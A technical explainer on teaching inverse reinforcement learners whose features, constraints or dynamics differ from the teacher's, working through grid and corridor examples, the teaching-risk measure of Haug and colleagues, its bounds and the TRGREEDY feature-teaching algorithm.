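# Teaching a reward learner whose features, constraints or world model differ from the teacher's

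## How a reward learner uses demonstrations and what its teacher assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers a reward function, a rule that scores situations by how desirable they are, from behaviour that it assumes to be good under that function. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL is useful where people can do a task more easily than they can write down what makes a performance good. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and much else. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could say with any confidence how much weight each should get.

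The learner learns from a teacher's demonstrations, which are trajectories, or sets of state-action pairs. Often the teacher is someone doing the task, but a teacher who already knows the reward and wants the learner to acquire it can choose what to show. The study of such choices is called machine teaching. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the learner sees the same features of the world as its teacher, is free to copy what it sees, and acts in a world that responds in the same way, though real learners often fail to meet one of these conditions.

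### A six-cell world

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid small enough to work through by hand:

| exit | grey | white |
|---|---|---|
| white | white | white |

An agent moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. A move into the outer wall leaves it in place. The episode ends at the exit, which counts as a white cell.

The grid is a Markov decision process: a set of states $S$ (the cells), a set of actions $A$, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The transition probabilities are called the *dynamics* of the environment, and they are all 0 or 1 here because every move succeeds. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma = 0.9$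 in this grid, so later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state.

Nearly all the work on teaching reward learners assumes a linear reward, $R(s) = \langle \mathbf{w}^*, \phi(s)\rangle$, where the vector $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $\mathbf{w}^*$ holds the true weight of each feature. In the grid, $\phi$ is $(1,0)$ for a white cell and $(0,1)$ for the grey one. Suppose the true weights are $(-0.2, -0.8)$, so that every cell costs something and the grey cell costs four times as much as a white one. Linearity lets the expected discounted reward of a whole policy collapse into a single product:

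$$R(\pi) = \langle \mathbf{w}^*, \mu(\pi)\rangle, \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature it collects. For an agent that starts in the top right cell, the shortcut along the top row has feature expectations $(1.81, 0.9)$ and earns $-1.08$. The detour through the bottom row passes five white cells, so it has feature expectations $(4.10, 0)$ and earns $-0.82$, which is better. Any two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward.

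### Many rewards fit one behaviour

A learner that watches the detour can narrow down the weights but cannot determine them exactly. Let $w_0$ be the weight of white and $w_1$ the weight of grey. The detour is at least as good as the shortcut when $2.539\,w_0 \geq w_1$, and heading for the exit is at least as good as wandering when $w_0 \leq 0$. Brown and Niekum show that these two inequalities describe exactly the weights under which the policy that is optimal under the true weights is optimal in every cell. The inequalities define a wedge in the plane that contains the true weights, $(-0.1, -0.9)$, and any positive multiple of either. Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, call reward functions like these *policy-equivalent* because they make the same policies optimal in the given environment. The tip of the wedge, $(0,0)$, is useless as an answer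 because it makes every policy optimal.

This problem has been known since the field began. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that in a fixed environment this set may be infinite. Requiring the reward to be linear in a few features removes much of this freedom. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that earn a bonus for acting randomly, without restricting the reward in this way. In their setting, a state's value is the total that the agent expects to collect from there on. For any choice of values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy, so even a learner that knows the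 whole policy has one free number per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to much more general state and action spaces. With the dynamics fixed, the reward is still undetermined up to potential shaping (adding $\gamma\Upsilon(s') - \Upsilon(s)$ to the reward of each step, for some function $\Upsilon$ of the state) and changes in places that optimal behaviour never reaches.

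Much of this ambiguity is harmless. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, rescaling and potential shaping never change which policy is optimal. The trouble comes from differences that do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never visited. Suppose the teacher starts in the bottom row of the grid and walks left, then up to the exit. That path implies only that $w_0 \leq 0$ and $w_1 \leq w_0$, so equal weights remain possible. A learner that settles on equal weights has no reason to avoid the grey cell. From the bottom middle cell it may go up through grey or left and then up, since both routes reach the exit in two moves. From the top right cell the shortcut is strictly shorter than the detour, so the learner takes it, at a *regret* of 0.26. (Regret is the true reward lost by following the learner's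 policy and not the best available one.)

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng avoided having to resolve the ambiguity by using *feature matching*. If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations equal those of the demonstrations, it will earn the same reward as the demonstrator under $\mathbf{w}^*$, whatever $\mathbf{w}^*$ is. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. It stops once the margin has fallen to some small $\epsilon$. The learner then draws a policy from the list at random at the start of each episode, with the odds set so that its average features are as close as possible to the demonstrator's. The weights found in each round need not resemble the true ones.

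In practice the learner has only a finite set of trajectories $\Xi$ to average over, which gives an estimate $\hat\mu(\Xi)$. With $k$ features, Abbeel and Ng prove that

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories suffice to perform within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that comes to about 175,000 trajectories. It is a worst-case figure. In the six-cell grid, with a fixed start and no chance involved, one trajectory of the optimal policy gives its feature expectations exactly.

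Matching has an ambiguity of its own, because many policies can share the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to break the tie with the principle of maximum entropy: among all the behaviours that match, choose the one that is least committed to anything the features do not require. Gleave and Toyer describe the later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, as the most popular formulation of IRL. It solves

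$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\pi)=\hat\mu(\Xi).$$

The learner maximises causal entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. "Causal" means that the randomness of each action is measured given only what has happened up to that point. Measuring the randomness of whole paths would also count the environment's chance events, which would push the learner towards actions with uncertain outcomes.

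The solution is a *softmax* policy, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with the entropy-adjusted reward expected to follow from it. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraint, so solving for the policy also gives the learner a reward function. The learner can also tolerate some error, because a mistake by the demonstrator is improbable under the model but not impossible.

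Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 version on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The route it rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the causal form to mean-field games, which model very large populations of interacting agents.

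### Ruling rewards out

A learner can also take the inequalities from the grid at face value. If the teacher takes action $a$ in state $s$, the learner assumes that no alternative $b$ would have been better:

$$\langle \mathbf{w}, \mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\rangle \geq 0 \quad\text{for every } b,$$

where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ holds the feature expectations of taking $a$ in $s$ and following the teacher's policy from then on. Each inequality slices away half of the space of weights, and the learner picks its reward from what is left.

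The choice of demonstration matters a great deal for this learner, even when every candidate is optimal. It can learn everything it needs from a path that starts in the top right cell of the grid, but not from one that starts in the bottom row. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) used this observation to build a teacher that estimates the volume of the remaining set by sampling random weights, then greedily adds whichever demonstration shrinks that volume most. A learner given randomly chosen demonstrations needed about 16 times as many to perform similarly on two of their four navigation tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two.

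Brown and Niekum found a flaw in the volume method. When a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the two inequalities combine into an equation, the remaining volume drops to zero, and the algorithm stops even if most of the reward is still undetermined. Their replacement lists the inequalities that define the full set of rewards under which the teacher's policy is optimal, then picks demonstrations until every inequality is covered. On random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, it chose 17 state-action pairs on average and left a regret of 0.001. The volume method stopped after 5 to 8 pairs, with regrets between 0.56 and 1.54.

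### The guarantee for an ideal learner

For a feature-matching learner, the teacher's job is easy. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, set out the argument. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy and $\pi^L$ the policy that the learner ends up with. Scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1. The teacher runs $\pi^*$ often enough that $\|\hat\mu(\Xi)-\mu(\pi^*)\| \leq \epsilon$, and the learner matches what it sees to the same accuracy, $\|\mu(\pi^L)-\hat\mu(\Xi)\| \leq \epsilon$. By the triangle inequality the two policies' feature expectations are then at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and since $\mathbf{w}^*$ has length at most 1,

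$$R(\pi^*) - R(\pi^L) = \langle \mathbf{w}^*, \mu(\pi^*)-\mu(\pi^L)\rangle \leq 2\epsilon.$$

The actual loss is often well below the bound. If one in twenty demonstrations in the grid mistakenly takes the shortcut, the demonstrated feature expectations lie 0.12 from the optimal ones. A learner that exactly matches the demonstrated expectations loses only 0.013 of reward, because the shortcut's smaller penalty from white cells offsets most of the penalty from the grey cell.

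The argument makes several assumptions. It multiplies $\mathbf{w}^*$ by a difference of feature vectors, so the features the learner matches must be the ones the reward depends on. The learner must be able and willing to come within $\epsilon$ of whatever the teacher shows. The dynamics must be the same for teacher and learner, because feature expectations depend on both the policy and the environment. For example, the detour takes four moves where every move succeeds, and more where some fail.

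The teacher also has to know the learning rule. Melo and Lopes note that the methods of Cakmak and Lopes and of Brown and Niekum assume a teacher who knows the target reward and can compute what the learner will infer from any demonstration. Brown and Niekum prove that three standard IRL algorithms draw the inferences their teacher assumes when the demonstrations contain no errors. But Melo and Lopes object that a learner can work out $\mu^{(s,a)}$ only if it knows, or can sample, what the teacher would do afterwards, which they consider often unrealistic.

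### Three kinds of mismatch

A human driver thinks in terms such as "that cyclist is about to turn", while a self-driving car works from distance sensors and cameras. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, use roughly this case to introduce a *feature mismatch*. They model it with a *worldview matrix* $A^L$, so that where the teacher sees $\phi(s)$, the learner observes $A^L\phi(s)$. In the six-cell grid, a learner that cannot tell grey from white has the worldview matrix $(1\;\;1)$, which adds the two features, so the learner can only count cells. Haug and colleagues call their measure of the mismatch's potential harm the *teaching risk*.

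Other learners can see everything the teacher does but still won't copy it. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine a robot that shows a vegetarian how to cook roast chicken. The vegetarian has a *preference constraint*, a limit that the learner puts on its own behaviour whatever the teacher shows. Such a limit can come from taste, caution or what the learner can physically do.

A *dynamics mismatch* is a difference between the dynamics behind the demonstrations and those that the learner faces or believes in. For example, a teacher might demonstrate braking on a dry road to a learner who will drive on ice, where pressing the pedal the same way has a different effect. There is also a mismatch if the learner will drive on the same dry road but wrongly believes it is icy. Melo and Lopes give a minimal formal example with two learners who differ only in the effect of one action, which always works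 for one learner but works only with probability $p$ for the other.

A teacher can ignore how any of these learners differs from it and demonstrate $\pi^*$, which Tschiatschek and colleagues call *learner-agnostic* teaching. A *learner-aware* teacher instead considers the policy $L(\pi^T)$ that the particular learner will derive from demonstrations of $\pi^T$, and looks for the $\pi^T$ that maximises $R(L(\pi^T))$, whether or not $\pi^T$ is itself a good way to do the task. Learner-aware teaching gains almost nothing with an ideal feature-matching learner, because demonstrating $\pi^*$ already brings that learner within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible reward.

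## Measuring the harm when the learner lacks features the reward depends on

The guarantee for an ideal learner requires a small difference between the teacher's feature expectation vector $\mu(\pi^T)$ and the learner's, $\mu(\pi^L)$. A learner with a worldview matrix $A^L$ cannot check that difference and can at most find a policy with $A^L\mu(\pi^L) \approx A^L\mu(\pi^T)$. Many different vectors $\mu(\pi^L)$ may satisfy this condition, and some of the corresponding policies may earn very little true reward.

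The matrix $A^L$ has a column for every feature the true reward may use and a row for every feature the learner observes. If the learner only lacks some features, each row selects one of the features it has. A row can also combine several features into one value, as $(1\;\;1)$ does for the learner that only counts cells. In the model of Haug and colleagues, the learner still knows which state it is in and can carry out any policy. The mismatch limits only the rewards it can consider, which all have the form $\langle \mathbf{w}, A^L\phi(s)\rangle$.

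### Five cells in a row

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells:

| cell 1 | cell 2 | cell 3 | cell 4 | cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The numbers are the rewards. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step, so each end cell allows only one move. Each cell has its own feature, but the learner observes only the middle cell's feature: $A^L = (0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0)$.

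The optimal policy heads right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, averaging 0.75 per step in the long run. The learner can extract only the discounted number of visits to the middle cell from a demonstration of this policy, which is 0.542 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The mirror-image policy, which heads left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, gives the same number but averages −0.75 per step. More demonstrations of the optimal policy won't help, because the learner already matches their visit count perfectly.

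Suppose the teacher instead goes to the middle and alternates between cells 3 and 4, which earns only 0.25 per step. The mirror image of this policy earns −0.25, and no other deterministic policy looks the same to the learner. This demonstration therefore has a better worst case than the earlier one, even though it earns less.

A safer demonstration exists, though. Only three cells offer a choice, so there are eight deterministic policies, which form four mirror pairs. A teacher that turns left in cell 2 and right in cells 3 and 4 gets stuck on the bad side from two of the five starting cells and averages just 0.15, but it never enters the middle unless it starts there. Any learner that matches this, even one that acts randomly, averages at least −0.15. To get this protection, the teacher gives up nearly all of the possible gain.

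Whether that is a good trade depends on how the learner breaks ties. Nothing a maximum causal entropy learner observes distinguishes left from right, so it would treat them alike and average exactly 0 after any of these demonstrations. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, describe similar averaging in a learner that copies actions. Their student starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student can see only a few cells around itself, so it learns to go left or right with equal probability at each step until an end comes into view. If each end is ten cells away and the student can see one cell ahead, this random walk takes 81 moves on average to bring an end into view, while keeping to one direction takes nine.

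An imitation learner can fail most of the time when it lacks information its teacher uses. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) trained teachers on information that their students could not observe. The teachers succeeded every time on three navigation tasks, while students that copied their actions succeeded in 24%, 12% and 28% of episodes. When the students received the same observations as the teachers, standard imitation methods matched or nearly matched the teachers.

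The worst of the three results came from a maze in which the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and the student sees only the three in front of it. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) proposes penalising the teacher for behaviour that its student cannot imitate. When Mammadov and colleagues also tried this method in the maze, the teacher's success rate fell to 95%, but the student's rose to 74%. As in the corridor, a slightly worse teacher produced a much better student. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because these students lacked information they needed to act, whereas the learner in the corridor can carry out any policy and lacks only a way to tell which is better.

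### The teaching risk

Two policies look the same to the learner when the difference between their feature expectations lies in the *kernel* of $A^L$, the set of vectors $v$ with $A^Lv = 0$. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as the most true reward that a difference of length 1 in the kernel can hide:

$$\rho(A^L;\mathbf{w}^*) = \max_{v\in\ker A^L,\;\|v\|\leq 1}\langle \mathbf{w}^*, v\rangle, \qquad \|\mathbf{w}^*\| = 1.$$

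The vector $\mathbf{w}^*$ is the sum of a part $p$ inside the kernel and a part $q$ orthogonal to it. Only $p$ contributes to $\langle \mathbf{w}^*, v\rangle$, which is largest when $v$ points the same way as $p$. The maximum is therefore $\rho = \|p\|$, the length of the projection of $\mathbf{w}^*$ onto the kernel. The risk is 0 if the learner's features can express the true reward exactly, and 1 if they capture none of it.

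In the corridor, the kernel contains every vector whose third entry is 0. The true weights, scaled to length 1, are $(-0.63, -0.32, 0, 0.32, 0.63)$. Their third entry is also 0, so projecting them onto the kernel leaves them unchanged, and the teaching risk is 1.

The six-cell grid gives a value in between. The kernel for the learner that only counts cells is the line through $(1,-1)$, and the true weights $(-0.2,-0.8)$, scaled to length 1, have a projection of length 0.51 onto it.

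If the learner matches the teacher exactly in its own worldview, the definition of the risk immediately bounds the loss:

$$|R(\pi^T) - R(\pi^L)| \leq \rho(A^L;\mathbf{w}^*)\cdot\|\mu(\pi^T)-\mu(\pi^L)\|.$$

Suppose the teacher demonstrates the detour from the top right cell of the grid, which passes through five cells and earns −0.82. The learner can match that count by stepping into the grey cell, bumping into the wall twice and then leaving through the exit, but this path earns −2.28. The feature expectations of the two paths are 3.45 apart. Multiplying this distance by the risk, and by 0.82 because the original weights have that length rather than 1, gives 1.46, which equals the reward lost. With only one direction in the kernel, the bound always holds with equality.

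### From risk to a guarantee

Real learners match their teacher only approximately. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues covers this case. If $\|A^L(\mu(\pi^T)-\mu(\pi^L))\| < \varepsilon$, then

$$|R(\pi^T)-R(\pi^L)| < \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A^L)} + \rho(A^L;\mathbf{w}^*)\cdot\operatorname{diam}\mu(\Pi).$$

Here $\mu(\Pi)$ is the set of feature expectations that policies in the environment can produce, and its diameter is the largest distance between any two points in the set. $\sigma(A^L)$ is the smallest factor by which $A^L$ stretches a vector orthogonal to its kernel.

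The proof splits $d = \mu(\pi^T)-\mu(\pi^L)$, like the weights, into a part $d_0$ in the kernel and a part $d_1$ orthogonal to the kernel.

- The learner registers $d_1$ but not $d_0$, so $A^Ld = A^Ld_1$. Since $A^L$ shrinks $d_1$ by a factor of $\sigma(A^L)$ at worst, $\|d_1\| < \varepsilon/\sigma(A^L)$. The weights have length 1, so $d_1$ changes the reward by less than $\varepsilon/\sigma(A^L)$.
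- The learner has no control over $d_0$. Its length is at most that of $d$, which is at most the diameter. By the definition of the risk, $d_0$ changes the reward by at most $\rho$ times its length.

Better matching shrinks the $\varepsilon$ term but doesn't change the other term. If the learner shares all its teacher's features, $A^L$ is the identity matrix, the risk is 0, $\sigma$ is 1, and only the matching error $\varepsilon$ remains. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) derives a similar bound for learners that copy actions. One term shrinks as the copying improves. The other is proportional to a quantity $\delta$ and disappears if the learner can use past observations to recover what only the expert sees.

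A learner with a teaching risk of 0 can still be unsafe. In the six-cell grid, a learner might see white cells normally but register the grey cell at a hundredth of its proper strength. The kernel of its matrix $A^L$ contains only the zero vector, so its teaching risk is 0, but $\sigma(A^L) = 0.01$. An error of 0.01 in the learner's units may therefore correspond to an error of 1 in the discounted time spent on grey. Rescaling all the learner's features together makes no difference, because it changes $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor.

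In the corridor, the theorem's bound is nearly tight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the diameter is 8.30 and the risk is 1, so the bound for a learner that matches perfectly is also 8.30. With the weights scaled to length 1, the optimal policy and its mirror image differ by 7.85 in discounted reward.

Abbeel and Ng had already considered rewards that the learner's features cannot fully express. They wrote the reward as a linear part plus an error in each state, and stated that their algorithm's loss is at most proportional to the largest error, which one must know to use the bound. Computing the teaching risk requires only the weights and the matrix, and it also shows which direction in feature space causes the problem.

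### When the best policy looks like a mistake

The risk also matters to learners that use demonstrations to rule out rewards. Suppose such a learner gives weight $w$ to the middle cell of the corridor. The optimal policy moves right from cell 2, which brings it to the middle sooner than moving left would, so $w \geq 0$. It also moves right from cell 4, which avoids the middle, so $w \leq 0$. Only $w = 0$ satisfies both, so the learner's reward is zero everywhere and every policy is equally good under it.

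Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalizes this problem: if the teaching risk is above 0, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent, except rewards that score all policies equally, such as zero everywhere. Their proof assumes that $\mu(\Pi)$ is a solid body with a smooth boundary. An optimal policy is at a boundary point where $\mathbf{w}^*$ is perpendicular to the surface, and a smooth surface has only one outward perpendicular direction at each point. Every reward the learner can represent corresponds to a direction at right angles to the kernel. If the risk is above 0, $\mathbf{w}^*$ is not one of those directions, so each of the learner's rewards is highest somewhere else on the surface.

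With two or more features, a finite decision process never satisfies the smoothness assumption. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work with the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Over all policies, these counts form a polytope, a shape with flat faces whose corners come from deterministic policies. Feature expectations are a linear function of the counts, so $\mu(\Pi)$ is a polytope too. In the corridor, the entries of $\mu(\pi)$ always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the polytope lies within a flat slice of the five-dimensional space.

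At a corner of a polytope, many directions point outwards, and the policy at that corner is optimal for all of them. These directions form the *normal cone*. The wedge of weights in the six-cell grid is an example. Proposition 1 fails there for a learner with $A^L = (1\;\;3)$, whose teaching risk is 0.08. This learner perceives the grey cell as equivalent to three white ones. It can represent the weights $(-1,-3)$, which lie inside the wedge, so the truly optimal policy is optimal under them too.

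Karwowski and colleagues show that when a proxy reward replaces the true one, the optimal policy moves to another corner only once the angle between the two rewards passes a critical value. The same geometry gives a threshold here, because the closest direction to $\mathbf{w}^*$ that the learner can represent is $q$, at an angle whose sine is $\rho$. If this angle is smaller than the angle from $\mathbf{w}^*$ to the nearest edge of the normal cone, the optimal policy is also optimal under $q$. In the six-cell grid, that holds for every learner with a risk below 0.13.

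Above the threshold, the risk alone does not determine whether the learner can find the best policy. A learner that represents the grey cell as two white ones has a risk of 0.22, and it understates the cell's danger so much that it prefers the shortcut if it gives cells any negative reward. A learner that represents it as a hundred white ones has a slightly higher risk, 0.23, but can still explain the teacher's detour, because exaggerating the danger leaves the best policy unchanged.

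A proposition close to the original does hold for agents that earn a bonus for acting randomly. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an entropy bonus keeps the optimal policy away from the boundary of the polytope. Potential shaping is then the only ambiguity in the reward, unless some other constraint binds. The learner can therefore explain such a policy as optimal only if it can represent the true reward up to potential shaping.

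Theorem 2 of Haug and colleagues bounds how bad the optimal policy can look, and its proof never uses the smooth boundary. There is a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_L^*$ of length 1 in the learner's own features for which

$$\max_{\mu\in\mu(\Pi)}\langle \mathbf{w}_L^*, A^L\mu\rangle - \langle \mathbf{w}_L^*, A^L\mu(\pi^*)\rangle \leq \frac{\operatorname{diam}\mu(\Pi)\cdot\|A^L\|\cdot\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

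where $\|A^L\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The proof starts from the fact that no policy beats $\pi^*$ under $\mathbf{w}^* = p + q$. If another policy beats it under $q$, it must lose at least as much under $p$. But $p$ has length $\rho$, so that loss cannot exceed $\rho$ times the diameter. Since $q$ is at right angles to the kernel, the learner can represent it as a reward. The remaining factors come from rewriting $q$, which has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, as a weight vector of length 1 in the learner's features.

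The bound approaches 0 as the risk does, and becomes infinite when the risk is 1. The theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists, so a learner may still settle on a different one.

Because of the flat slice, the teaching risk also counts parts of $\mathbf{w}^*$ that have no effect on the ranking of policies. If all five cells of the corridor had the same reward, every policy would earn the same and no learner could do any harm, yet the teaching risk for the learner that sees only the middle would be 0.89. When comparing rewards, Karwowski and colleagues avoid this problem by first projecting the rewards onto the directions in which policies can differ. A teacher could do the same by keeping only the kernel directions that lie within the slice. For a learner that matches exactly, the bound would still hold and could only get tighter.

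### Random worldviews on a larger grid

Haug and colleagues tested how well the risk tracks performance on a 20-by-20 grid divided into blocks of two by two cells. Each of the 100 blocks had its own feature. For each $\ell$ from 1 to 100, they drew five random worldview matrices with $\ell$ rows, each with a new random reward. The learner then tried to match the optimal policy's feature expectations, as seen through its matrix. They scaled performance so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

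The learner used the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which keeps a running point in feature space, starting at the feature expectations of an arbitrary policy. In each round, the algorithm uses the vector from that point to the teacher's feature expectations as the reward weights and finds the best policy for them. It then draws a line from the running point to the new policy's feature expectations and moves the running point to the place on that line nearest the teacher's. The learner worked only with vectors already transformed by its worldview matrix, so it could not detect an error in that matrix's kernel.

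Performance varied widely at high risk and less as the risk fell. One would expect this if the risk measures potential harm, because a learner with a poor worldview may still happen to find a good policy, as many did.

It is harder to tell how much of the effect is due to the risk itself. If the matrices favour no particular direction, the kernel of a matrix with $\ell$ rows covers $100-\ell$ of the 100 dimensions, and the risk is close to $\sqrt{1-\ell/100}$. A learner then needs about 75 features to bring its risk down to 0.5. The number of features nearly determines the risk in an experiment like this, so counting the features the learner lacks would probably have predicted the spread about as well. The risk can only predict better than that count when learners with equally many features lack different ones, which matters when the teacher has to choose a feature to add.

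Haug and colleagues also found the bound in Theorem 1 overly conservative, since learners often did well even at fairly high risk. The bound assumes that the learner's policy differs from the teacher's by the full diameter, in the most harmful direction that the learner cannot see. When each state has exactly one feature, the diameter can be as large as $\sqrt{2}/(1-\gamma)$. But with 100 random weights, the best and worst cells differ in reward by only about 0.5, so no two policies can differ in discounted reward by more than about $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. If the diameter is near its maximum, the bound exceeds this limit until the risk drops to about 0.35, which would require a random worldview with nearly 90 rows.

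Weaker discounting made the task easier for learners with poor worldviews. Haug and colleagues explain that under heavy discounting an agent has to reach a good cell quickly, so it needs to recognise the ones nearby. If later rewards count for almost as much as early ones, the agent only needs to know of one good cell somewhere on the grid. Theorem 1 does not capture this effect. Its diameter term grows roughly in proportion to the total reward at stake as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the guarantee hardly changes as a share of that total. Weaker discounting does not help every learner, though. In the corridor, the mirror-image policy averages −0.75 however little the agent discounts.

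### Computing the risk and what it requires

The calculation is short. A singular value decomposition of $A^L$, a standard routine in numerical software, gives a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the kernel. If these are the columns of a matrix $N$, then

$$\rho(A^L;\mathbf{w}^*) = \|N^{\top}\mathbf{w}^*\|.$$

Equivalently, the teacher can use least squares to fit $\mathbf{w}^*$ as a weighted sum of the rows of $A^L$ and measure the residual. The decomposition also gives $\sigma(A^L)$, the smallest singular value above 0. Both numbers are useful because the risk falls by the same amount whether the learner registers a feature weakly or strongly.

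To compute the risk, the teacher needs the true weights and the kernel of the worldview matrix, but not the learner's algorithm. The risk does not depend on the dynamics, although the diameter in Theorem 1 does. To predict the learner's actual performance, however, the teacher has to simulate its learning, and the prediction may be wrong if the real learner breaks ties differently.

Computing the risk requires knowing the weights $\mathbf{w}^*$, which is a strong requirement. A reviewer of Haug and colleagues' paper asked how anyone could do this in practice, since people usually turn to IRL when $\mathbf{w}^*$ is unknown. The formula suits a teacher that already has an explicit reward to pass on. With no information about $\mathbf{w}^*$, the worst-case risk is 1 for any learner whose kernel contains a nonzero vector. Another reviewer pointed out that the theory and experiments cover only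 learners whose features are linear functions of the teacher's. This excludes, for example, a learner that sees camera pixels when the teacher's features include whether a cyclist is about to turn.

The teacher also has to find out which features the learner has. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, simulated teachers showing a robot how to sort objects into bins. Before each demonstration, the robot indicated which bin it expected the teacher to choose, moving more slowly when it was less confident. If the robot lacked a relevant feature, this feedback did not help the teacher find more effective examples, because no example could teach the task. But a teacher that considered several possible feature sets could use the feedback to quickly work out which features were missing and estimate the robot's performance almost perfectly. Without feedback,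 teachers greatly overestimated how much the robot had learned.

Huang and colleagues note that this works only if the robot's true feature set is among the possibilities the teacher considers. They suggest considering every subset of the known features. This is easy for the three features in their simulation, which have only eight subsets, but the 100 features of the 20-by-20 grid have about $10^{30}$ subsets.

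## Choosing which features to teach the learner

Demonstrations do not change the learner's worldview matrix $A^L$. In the five-cell corridor, the learner can only count visits to the middle cell, and every policy has a mirror image that looks the same to the learner but earns exactly the opposite reward. Whatever the teacher demonstrates, the worst policy that looks the same to the learner as the demonstration therefore earns an average reward of 0 or less, so only changing $A^L$ can guarantee this learner a positive reward.

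Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher add features as well as give demonstrations. A new feature is a vector $f$ whose value in state $s$ is $\langle f, \phi(s)\rangle$, and the learner appends it to $A^L$ as an extra row. Adding a feature could mean installing a sensor or supplying another input to a machine, or pointing out to a person a quantity they had overlooked, such as the gap to the car in front. The learner still needs demonstrations to work out how much the new feature matters and whether higher values are good or bad.

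An extra row shrinks the kernel. A difference between two policies now stays hidden only if it was hidden before and also leaves the new feature's total unchanged. Let $p$ be the part of the true weights $\mathbf{w}^*$ that lies in the old kernel, so that the teaching risk is $\rho = \|p\|$. Let $f_0$ be the part of $f$ in the old kernel, which is what the learner could not already compute from its other features. If $\theta$ is the angle between the lines through $p$ and $f_0$, the new risk is

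$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho\,\sin\theta.$$

Adding a feature never increases the risk. It eliminates the risk if the feature's $f_0$ is parallel to $p$, and leaves it unchanged if $f_0$ is perpendicular to $p$.

### TRGREEDY

Haug and colleagues' algorithm, TRGREEDY, starts with a finite set of teachable features and repeats three steps:

1. For each feature it has not yet taught, the teacher computes the risk that the learner would have with that feature added.
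2. The teacher teaches the feature that gives the lowest risk, and the learner adds it to $A^L$.
3. The teacher demonstrates its policy, and the learner looks for a policy that matches the demonstrated feature expectations as seen through the enlarged matrix.

In the corridor, suppose the teacher can teach the learner to recognise any single cell. With the true weights scaled to length 1, their squares are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The squared risk is the sum of these numbers over the cells that the learner cannot recognise, so TRGREEDY teaches the two end cells first and then the two next to them:

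| Cells the learner recognises | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 3, 5 | 0.775 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 0.447 |
| 3, 5, 1, 4 | 0.316 |
| 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 0 |

Cells 1 and 5 tie in the first round, as do cells 2 and 4 in the third.

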